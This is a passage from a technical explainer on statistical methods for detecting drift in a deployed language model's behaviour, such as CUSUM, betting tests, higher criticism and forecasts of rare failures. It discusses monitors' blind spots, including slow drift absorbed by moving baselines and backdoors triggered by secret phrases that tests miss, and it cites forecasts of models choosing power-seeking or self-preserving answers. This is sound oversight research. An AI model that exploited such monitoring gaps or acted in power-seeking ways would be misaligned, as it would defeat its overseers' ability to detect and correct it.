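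Small counts also need an exact test for drift. Suppose the two-week baseline has no failures in 1,400 replies and the following week has a few in 700. If nothing has changed, each failure had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later week. The probability that they all did is 33% for one failure, 11% for two and about 4% for three. The new week would therefore need at least three failures to be significant at the 5% level in a test for a rise.

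### Most flags can be false

The rarer a behaviour is, the larger the share of an evaluator's flags that are false alarms. Suppose an evaluator flags 90% of real failures and 1% of acceptable replies, and the true failure rate is 0.1%. In 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable replies, so about 8% of its 1,089 flags are real failures.

In the running example, this judge would produce about one flag a day and a correct one about every 11 days. The chart would show a steady failure rate of 1.1%, made up almost entirely of the judge's mistakes. If the true rate doubled to 0.2%, the flagged rate would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. Detecting the doubling would take about 222,000 replies per period, compared with 23,500 for an error-free judge.

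At this scale, a person can weed out false flags by reading one flagged reply a day. A provider that scored 10 million conversations a day would get more than 100,000 flags and would need a second automatic stage. If a second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a reply would raise the share of flags that are real from 8% to 89%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two judges tend to misjudge some of the same replies. Rescoring with the original judge would help even less, given Messing's finding that repeated calls to one judge vary little.

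The flagged rate also limits how high the false-positive rate can be. The graders in OpenAI's simulation flagged calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, so they wrongly flagged at most about 1.7 per 100,000. That limit is several hundred times lower than the false-positive rate of the judge in this example. But the flagged rate doesn't show how many of the flags were correct, and Williams and colleagues accept that their forecasts depend on accurate graders.

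### Elicitation probabilities

A 0.1% failure rate across 50 questions could mean that every question fails once in 1,000 replies, or that one question fails 5% of the time and the rest never fail. A question's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour.

After a rare failure, a tester needs only a few dozen more replies to the same question to help tell whether it fails fairly often or almost never. With 60 more replies, the chance of at least one more failure is 95% if the question fails 5% of the time and 6% if it fails 0.1% of the time. These replies should stay out of the daily failure rate, because the tester collected them only after seeing a failure.

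*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. A question that has never produced a failure may still have a measurable probability of producing one. If the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions, a tester can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

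The forecast starts from the elicitation probability of each test question. The tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies and counting failures. If the behaviour is producing one specific text, the tester can also calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each token.

The next step converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which increases with *p* and spreads out the values near the top. The tester then ranks the questions by score and takes the ten highest. For each of these, *S* is the estimated share of all questions that would score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions log *S* falls roughly in a straight line at the upper end:

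log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten points. For a deployment with *n* questions, the expected highest score is roughly the one that a share 1/*n* of questions exceeds. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives

ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and reversing the first conversion turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Extending a line through these two points predicts that the highest elicitation probability would be about 5% among 10,000 questions, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million. No question in the test was likely to elicit the behaviour in a single reply, but a large deployment would include some that elicit it regularly.

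The worst question is not the only source of risk. If each of *n* questions gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

the earlier formula with a separate probability for every question. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single question has a high elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts are

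Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests per substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

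The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten. If the 72% figure and this average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts are usually roughly right, but occasionally too far off to be useful. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

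They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the simpler method. The questions were synthetic and had two options, so the result may not apply to open conversation.

All the forecasts assume that test questions and deployment questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated both sets in the same way, so the assumption held in their experiments. It may not hold in deployment, because users change their habits and people who want to misuse a model adapt to its defences.

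In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They explain how this can happen even when the two sets come from the same distribution. Random variation among the top ten scores usually pushes the forecast up, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. If the true tail is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. The third source of error is a rare kind of message missing from the test set, which always pushes the forecast down. If one message in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test set of 1,000 will probably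 contain none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. When one model writes all the requests from one set of instructions, they are likely to be more uniform than real messages, which may be why the original tests did not show this problem.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also applies extreme value theory to unseen questions and reports that it works. The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly split the 7,725 versions, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Almost every request had paraphrases in both sets, so the test could not show how accurate the forecast would be for a new kind of request.

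Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. Only someone who controls the model's training can use this method, and they tried it on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The running example mostly lacks the data for this forecast. Its two-week baseline has 28 replies per claim. A claim with no failures has an estimated elicitation probability of zero, for which the score ψ is undefined. Even with good estimates, the ten highest of 50 claims are the top fifth, which is hardly the extreme tail. To measure elicitation probabilities by repetition, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 questions, about a million replies in all.

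Probes need fewer requests when the provider reveals token probabilities. If the probe asks for a yes-or-no answer and the model replies without reasoning first, the probability of "Yes" as the first token is the elicitation probability. One request then shows whether it has risen from 0.01% to 1%, a change that would take hundreds of replies to notice by counting. As noted earlier, though, a model may behave differently when it has to answer in one word.

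### Concentrating replies where failures are likely

Other methods try to produce more failures and must then correct for having done so. Searching for prompts that break a model can find a failure quickly, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

Liu and colleagues shift sampling towards replies that may turn harmful while the model is still writing them. Suppose a model has begun 100 replies to one question, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look as if they may turn harmful. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It reduces the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100. If five of the copies and none of the other replies turn harmful, the estimated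 rate of harmful replies is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. An estimate from 100 ordinary replies could only be a multiple of 1%.

The estimate is correct on average even if the early signs are misleading, though poor signs make it noisier. The tester has to read these signs from the model's internal activity, and also pause and copy unfinished replies. A provider can do both, but an outsider with ordinary access to a commercial model cannot.

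*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and replies. The method scores replies for severity, keeps the prompts that produced the most severe ones, and searches near those for prompts whose replies are at least as severe. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The paper applies this method to excessively long and repetitive replies, and needed as few as 200 replies for an estimate.

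That is two days of the running example's budget, but the saving depends on conditions that the probe does not meet. The method needs a graded measure such as length, because pass-or-fail scores give the search no gradual improvement to follow. It also runs the models at temperature zero. Most importantly, its prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

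### When only a few questions change

If one of the 50 claims goes from never fooling the model to fooling it 60% of the time, the average failure rate rises by 60/50, or 1.2 percentage points. If ten other claims already fool the model half the time, the difference between one week and the two-week baseline has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so the rise can't be reliably distinguished from random variation. Averaging over questions can hide this change, just as averaging over seven behaviours hid the drift in Kaplan's preliminary run. Detecting the change from the average with 80% power would take about 57 days of replies before it and 57 after.

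The change is obvious in the replies to that one claim, with no failures in 28 baseline replies and about eight in 14 in the new week. But the tester did not know in advance which claim to look at, and testing all 50 claims at the 5% level could produce two or three false alarms every time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 50 tests at or below 5%. For a claim with no failures in the baseline, six failures in 14 replies are enough to meet the 0.001 threshold in an exact test. A claim that now fails 60% of the time has a 94% chance of failing at least six times in 14 replies.

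The table compares this approach with a test of the average for three kinds of change. Both tests are only for detecting rises, use one week of new replies and the two-week baseline, and have a false-alarm chance of about 5% or less.

| Change | Rise in the average | Detected by the average | Detected by separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, 0% to 60% | 1.2 points | 32% | 94% |
| 5 claims, 0% to 25% | 2.5 points | 75% | 45% |
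| 40 claims, 0% to 5% | 4.0 points | 96% | under 1% |

Neither test covers all three cases, so a probe should run both and divide the 5% between them. Each claim then needs seven failures instead of six, which lowers the chance of detecting the change in the first row from 94% to 85%.

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the smallest p-value with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then flags that question and all those ranked before it. This helps identify more of the changed questions once some of them stand out.

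### Higher criticism

If the answers to several questions change slightly, none may pass a corrected threshold, but there may still be too many moderately small p-values to be a coincidence. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the comparison with chance in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would be expected to give 12.5.

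Tukey suggested testing the number of significant results itself, a method he called higher criticism. For *n* tests, the statistic is

√*n* × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95),

and he took a value of 2 or more as a sign that something is going on. If six of the 50 claims have p-values just below 0.05, the statistic is 2.3, although all six are far from the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001.

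The 5% level is arbitrary, and another level might separate changed questions from unchanged ones more clearly. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, therefore calculate the statistic at every level up to a chosen limit and take the largest value. With the p-values in increasing order, *p*₍₁₎ to *p*₍ₙ₎, this is

HC = max √*n* × (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √[*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎)],

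where the maximum is over the ranks *i* up to that limit.

They then ask how large a change must be before any method can detect it. In their model, each unchanged question gives a z-score (a difference in standard errors) from a normal distribution centred on zero. A small share of questions, *n*^(−β), have z-scores centred on √(2*r* log *n*) instead. The exponent β, between 1/2 and 1, measures how sparse the changes are, and *r* measures how strong they are. As *n* grows, reliable detection is possible only if *r* exceeds

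- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

This is the detection boundary. Every method fails below it, even one designed using the true values of β and *r*, while higher criticism succeeds above it without needing either value. Running separate tests with a Bonferroni correction amounts to using only the largest z-score, and this reaches the boundary only when β is at least 3/4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same limitation. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout this range because the few changed questions have too little effect on the sum.

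For 50 questions, β = 3/4 corresponds to about three changed questions and β = 1/2 to about seven. Higher criticism should therefore outperform separate tests when between three and seven questions change moderately, as in the middle row of the table. With 10,000 questions, the range would be 10 to 100.

But these results describe what happens as *n* becomes very large, far beyond 50. Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests, of which 1,000 had z-scores centred on about 2. They calculate that for weaker changes even 10 billion tests might not give a clear result, and they leave open how well the theory describes small samples.

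In small samples, a single very small p-value can also dominate their formula. One p-value of 0.0002 among 50 gives a value of 9.9, and an unchanged system would produce at least one p-value that small among 50 about 1% of the time. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant that evaluates the statistic only at p-values above 1/*n*, which is 0.02 here. This variant is steadier but can rarely detect a single claim that jumps from 0% to 60%, so it cannot replace the separate tests.

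The theory also assumes that p-values from unchanged questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in the running example, a claim with no failures in either period has a p-value of 1. Instead of using a published threshold, the tester can shuffle each claim's 42 replies between the baseline and the new week, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this several thousand times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. With so few questions, the average and the separate tests should come first. Higher criticism is more attractive for a probe with hundreds or thousands of questions.

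Whichever test flags a change, the tester should collect new replies to the questions whose replies appear to have changed most. Twenty new replies would use a fifth of one day's budget and avoid the overestimate that comes from selecting the largest of many measured changes. Asking a paraphrase as well would show whether the model's replies have changed on the subject or only for one wording.

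## Repeated testing and alarm rules

The sample sizes given so far are for a single comparison planned in advance. A continuous probe makes a new comparison every day, and each one is another chance of a false alarm.

### Why a daily test at the 5% level fails

If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level raises no alarm on a given day with probability 0.95. Over 30 independent days, the probability of no alarm is 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is about 79%.

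Testing all the replies collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm but doesn't stop it. The tests then overlap, and the chance of a false alarm is a little over a quarter within 30 days and keeps rising after that. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model never changes. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the warning about repeated testing to William Feller, who noticed the practice in studies of extrasensory perception in 1940.

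Li measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms, using the stream of rescored anchors described in the section on evaluators. A test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

An obvious fix is to apply the Bonferroni correction to the days of a month, dividing the 5% significance level by 30. With a baseline failure rate of 5%, the running example would then need at least 13 failures in a day to raise an alarm. But this rule, a form of the Shewhart chart used in factories, tests each day separately. If the failure rate rose permanently to 8%, a day with at least 13 failures would occur only about once every 18 days, even though pooling two weeks of replies would make the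 rise fairly clear.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running score *W* that starts at zero. After each reply the tester updates it to

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ),

where ℓₙ is the logarithm of how much likelier that reply is after the change than before it. If *p*₀ is the old failure rate and *p*₁ the rate the tester wants to detect, a failure adds log(*p*₁/*p*₀) and a pass adds log[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], which is negative. The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

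For a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, each failure adds 0.69 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.054. A day with five failures lowers the score by about 1.7, or leaves it near zero if it was already there, and a day with ten failures raises it by about 2.1. Without the floor at zero, months of good behaviour would push the score far below zero, and new failures would first have to bring it back up.

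CUSUM will also raise a false alarm eventually, so testers describe it by its average run length, γ, the average number of replies between false alarms. Setting *b* = log γ (a natural logarithm) guarantees an average run length of at least γ. The average delay before a real change triggers the alarm is then approximately

log γ / *I*, with *I* = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) log[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)].

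*I* is the information per reply, the average amount each reply adds to the score after the change. For one false alarm per 10,000 replies (100 days in the running example), log γ is 9.2. The formula then gives a delay of about 450 replies for a rise from 5% to 10% and about 2,350 for a rise from 1% to 2%.

These delays are longer than necessary because the guarantee is very conservative. With a threshold of 9.2, the rule for the first case would raise a false alarm only once in several hundred thousand replies. The tester can shorten the delays by lowering the threshold until false alarms occur about once per 10,000 replies.

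| Rise | Information per reply | Delay with a threshold of 9.2 | Threshold for one false alarm per 10,000 replies | Delay with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.0207 | about 450 replies | about 5 | about 200 replies |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | about 2,350 replies | about 3.4 | about 670 replies |

With the lower thresholds, CUSUM takes about as long to detect a change as the single planned comparison with a known old rate (see the section on sample sizes), and the tester does not have to guess when the change will come.

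Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. At the cautious threshold, making them ten times rarer increases the delay by 25%. The size of the change matters much more. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves a bound on the delay that grows with log γ divided by the square of the gap between the old and new averages, so halving the change roughly quadruples the delay, as it does in a single comparison.

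The choice of *p*₁ also limits which increases the rule can detect reliably. With the settings for 5% to 10%, the score drifts upwards only if more than 7.2% of replies fail. A lasting rise to 6.5% would trigger alarms somewhat more often than chance does, but the delay before an alarm would be unpredictable. A tester who wants to detect such a rise has to choose a smaller *p*₁ and wait longer to detect large ones. Detecting improvements requires a second score that rises when failures become rarer. Adding it roughly doubles the number of false alarms if both scores have the same average run length.

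### Setting the threshold on the right data

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates the average run length by running the detector over text known to contain no hallucinations, resetting it after each alarm, and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. The running example's two-week baseline of 1,400 replies is too short to show how often a one-in-10,000 event occurs, but the tester can build much longer streams by drawing days from it at random. Drawing whole days instead of single replies preserves some of the variation between days.

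The false alarm rate depends on how accurately the baseline is estimated. With 1,400 replies and a 5% failure rate, the baseline has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the true rate is 5.6%, false alarms come about every 40 days instead of every 100.

Thresholds also transfer badly between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for long conversations on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16 respectively, but raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without scheduled drift. In another part of the study, quality declined from the first turn, so the monitor had no stable baseline. A behaviour probe has a similar problem if its two baseline weeks fall during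 a gradual rollout.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting can give a stronger guarantee than CUSUM, which ensures that false alarms are infrequent. It can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often the tester looks.

Ramdas and colleagues describe the tester as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each reply, the tester chooses a factor to multiply the money by for each possible outcome. The factors must average no more than 1 if the hypothesis is true. To test for a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, the tester can multiply by 2 after a failure and by 0.947 after a pass. At a true rate of 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, or about 1, so the game is fair. The tester's wealth after *n* replies is the product of all *n* factors.

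The chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α in such a game is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). If a gambler could reach 20 units with a probability above 5%, stopping there would give an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. A tester who raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20 can therefore check after every reply and still keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process.

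If the failure rate is 10% from the start, wealth reaches 20 after about 150 replies. Detection is slower when the change comes late, because the logarithm of wealth moves by the same steps as the CUSUM score but has no floor at zero. After 1,000 replies with no change, wealth has typically fallen below a ten-millionth of a unit, and detecting a rise to 10% then takes about 950 more replies.

One solution is to send in a new gambler, with one new unit, at every reply. The total wealth *T* then follows

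*T*ₙ = (1 + *T*ₙ₋₁) × (the factor for reply *n*),

which is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical rule that Xie and colleagues describe. Gamblers who start just before the change have lost little, so the delay no longer depends on how long the system was stable. But new gamblers keep arriving, so the lifetime promise is lost and the tester again controls only the average run length. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this combination of betting and change detection to data whose distribution the tester cannot specify, with explicit limits on the average delay.

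A regulator who will make one decision about a certified model may prefer a rule that limits the probability of any false alarm over the model's lifetime. For a probe that runs for years, it is reasonable to accept occasional false alarms in exchange for faster detection.

Betting also lets the tester choose questions more freely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when the auditor picks each new case based on earlier results and stops at any time. Testers could use this to follow up suspicious questions, provided they fix each bet before the reply arrives.

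Li compared a betting test with the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. After calibration on 60 unchanged streams, Page–Hinkley stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate, but it detected the switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. The betting test, which needed no such calibration, detected the switch in 97% and 83% of runs, respectively. But the change always came a quarter of the way through a short stream, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the tests would perform on a change after months of stability.

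### Richter and colleagues' auditing test

The examples above use pass-or-fail scores and bets based on a chosen new rate. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test that learns from the data what to bet on. The test uses only prompts and replies, and it works with any score between 0 and 1.

The test sends each prompt to both a baseline model and the current model, and scores both replies. A small neural network then turns each score into a number φ between −½ and ½. The network has learned from earlier batches which scores are more typical of the baseline model, and gives those a higher φ. For each pair, the tester's wealth is multiplied by

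(1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε,

where ε is a tolerance. With ε at zero, a φ of 0.2 for the baseline reply and −0.1 for the current one multiplies wealth by 1.3. If wealth reaches 20, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new batch as well, and the test continues. Because the network is fixed before each batch arrives, it cannot profit on average when the two models behave identically.

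When the tolerance ε is above zero, the test reports a change only if the two score distributions differ by more than ε. Richter and colleagues define the distance as the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could produce. If the distance is ε or less, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

In the main experiment, they took instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral and Gemma (7 billion each) and removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, saving ten checkpoints of each model. The prompts came from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the replies for toxicity. They tested each checkpoint 48 times with up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs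 even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts when a checkpoint had changed more, and many detections took only hundreds.

The false alarm test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. In the same test on the ten altered Llama checkpoints, one had false alarms in two of 24 runs (8%) and the others had none. If the true rate were 5%, at least two false alarms in 24 runs would occur about a third of the time. Twenty-four runs are too few to check the false alarm guarantee closely, so confidence in it has to come from the mathematics.

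They also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test, after every batch of 25. Across the three models it raised four false alarms in 72 runs, compared with one for the betting test. This is weak evidence by itself that repeated testing inflates false alarms. Li's results show the inflation much more clearly.

In the running example, 2,000 prompts would take 20 days, and the tester would need either stored baseline replies to all of them or continued access to the old model. Repeatedly asking about the same 50 claims would test for a change on those claims only. Richter and colleagues also found that random errors in the scores delay detection but don't prevent it. They warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase activates.

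### Any change or a change that matters

A test with no tolerance will eventually detect any real difference in the scores, however small. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* tests the stricter null hypothesis that the model's parameters are exactly the same. This suits an auditor who has certified one particular version. A team that updates its model every week already knows the model has changed, and needs to know whether a behaviour has changed too much.

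To set a tolerance for toxicity, Richter and colleagues used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test detected in every run all five versions of Llama that they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as describing code or answering grammar questions. One of those versions was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. The detection rate fell as they raised the tolerance towards each version's estimated distance from the original.

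For translation into and out of English, they tolerated as much change as would result from adding worked examples to the prompt. The examples raised the small Llama model's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177. A different model, Aya-23-8B, scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

For larger models, the same method gave a tolerance about eight times as wide, because worked examples raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 0.079 to 0.121. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, more than 50% higher than Llama without examples, yet the test found no change in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. This was the correct result for that tolerance, but the test might also have failed to report a fall of the same size. The distance is also hard to interpret because its estimates kept growing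 as Richter and colleagues trained the network on more data.

When a probe is scored pass or fail, the tester can set the tolerance in percentage points. Suppose the baseline in the running example is 5% and the tester accepts any rate up to 7%. The tester then replaces 5% with 7% as the old rate in the CUSUM formula. Tolerating small changes in this way also makes fairly large ones slower to confirm. For a rise to 10%, the information per reply falls from 0.0207 to 0.0062, and the delay at the cautious threshold grows from about 450 replies to about 1,500.

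### Slow drift and moving baselines

A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. After a legitimate update, the alarm may sound every few days until the tester replaces the baseline. A moving baseline, such as the previous two weeks, avoids this but can absorb slow drift.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Alarm limits set from an early period soon produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on the latest 200 steps adapted to the learning and produced few alarms. One agent then began to give useless answers, up to 75% of the time. The moving limits detected this change when it happened over ten steps, but when it took 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the other agents' accuracy declined without a clear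 alarm. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between adapting to learning and detecting gradual failure.

In the running example, suppose the failure rate rises by 0.1 points a day, from 5% to 10% over 50 days. The latest week's rate is never more than about one point above that of the two weeks before it, which is less than one standard error. The last week's rate is 4.7 points above the original baseline, or about 3.6 standard errors. The tester should therefore keep the first baseline and compare new results with it at planned intervals, even if a recent baseline is also used to catch sudden changes. Comparison with the first baseline still shows the total change after the tester accepts an update and resets the daily alarm.

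### Temporary faults and server noise

CUSUM works best when a change lasts. If the running example's failure rate is 10% every Monday and 5% on other days, the score rises by about 2 on Monday and falls back by Wednesday, so the fault may go unnoticed for months. To catch short, severe faults, the tester can add the single-day limit of 13 failures. Xie and colleagues note that a Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change when it occurs. At a steady 5%, the limit would raise a false alarm about once in two years, and it would catch 97% of days on which the rate reached 20%. To find weak faults that recur, the tester needs planned comparisons by weekday or time of day.

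Some faults affect only part of the traffic. If the normal failure rate is 5% and one request in ten goes to a faulty server where half the replies fail, the overall failure rate rises to 9.5%. CUSUM would correctly treat this as a lasting change, but a tester who repeats a few questions by hand will probably reach only healthy servers and may wrongly dismiss the alarm.

Ordinary differences between servers cause the opposite problem by making daily rates vary more than the sampling formulas predict. At a 5% failure rate, 100 replies have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the system itself varies by another 2 points from day to day, false alarms can become several times as frequent. The same-day null test described earlier shows how much of the daily variation comes from sampling, and the tester can raise the threshold to allow for the rest. Chauvin and colleagues left a very wide margin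 when they monitored 189 live services every hour. They raised an alarm only when the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 samples was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average.

### After an alarm

At one false alarm per 100 days, the running example would produce three or four false alarms a year. If the provider also makes four detectable changes a year, about half of all alarms will reflect real changes, so an alarm should prompt an investigation before anyone concludes that the model has changed.

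First, the tester should collect new replies and keep them separate from the ones that triggered the alarm, because those probably overstate the change. The 230 replies calculated earlier are enough to test for a rise from 5% to 10%. This is a single planned comparison, so an ordinary test at the 5% level is valid again. A normal result may mean a false alarm or a fault that has ended, and spreading the new requests over a day or two makes it easier to tell which.

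The next step is to rescore the stored baseline replies with the current judge. If it also flags more of these than it used to, the judge has changed. Deciding too soon increases the risk of wrongly attributing the change to the deployed system. In Li's experiment with the stricter judge, the monitor made this error in 29 of 120 runs on the first dataset with a window of 50 replies, compared with 10 runs with a window of 300.

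If the rise survives both checks, the tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They can send the same questions to a dated version of the model, to the reference model, or through the API without the usual system prompt. A rise that appears only with the system prompt points to the prompt or to how the model now responds to it. The alarm comes some time after the change, so the tester should search release notes and server logs from around the last date the CUSUM score was zero, which is a rough estimate of when the change began.

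The response to an alarm depends on who runs the probe. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists recalibration, switching to a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature. Most of these are open only to the provider or to a company that builds on the model, but an outside tester can publish the evidence and ask for an explanation. Xie adds that guarantees calibrated before the change may no longer hold and may have to be rebuilt. In the running example, rebuilding them requires another two weeks of baseline replies, and the old baseline and threshold should stay in use during that time.

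## Cheap detectors of any change in the model

The probe in the running example uses 100 replies a day to estimate how often one behaviour occurs. A tester who only wants to know whether the model has changed can ignore behaviour and choose the requests that are most sensitive to any change. Two detectors of this kind cost less than three dollars a year to run and can pick up changes far too small for a behaviour probe to detect.

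### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return not only the token that the model picked but also the logarithms of the highest token probabilities, known as log probabilities.

Suppose the probability of one token rises from 30% to 31%. A tester who counts how often the model picks that token needs about 33,000 replies before the change and as many after it to detect the change with 80% power. A tester who can read the token's log probability needs far fewer, because it rises by 0.033. If repeated readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between the mean of ten readings before the change and ten after has a standard error of about 0.009, so the rise is nearly four standard errors.

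Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest value in that response, since its true value can't be higher. They then average each token's log probability over the earlier requests (*a*ᵢ) and over the later ones (*b*ᵢ). The test statistic is the average gap over all *k* tokens seen in either period:

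*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ|) / *k*.

*S* is above zero even when nothing has changed, because the readings fluctuate. A permutation test, the shuffling method described earlier for higher criticism, shows how large *S* gets by chance.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made some versions by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 real conversations, and others by removing weights or adding random noise. Each test used ten samples per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered one. Chauvin and colleagues mixed their requests with other traffic to imitate the noise of a busy server.

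They summarise accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher statistic than a test of an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares log-probability tracking with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer replies.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
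|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 20,000 | $146 |

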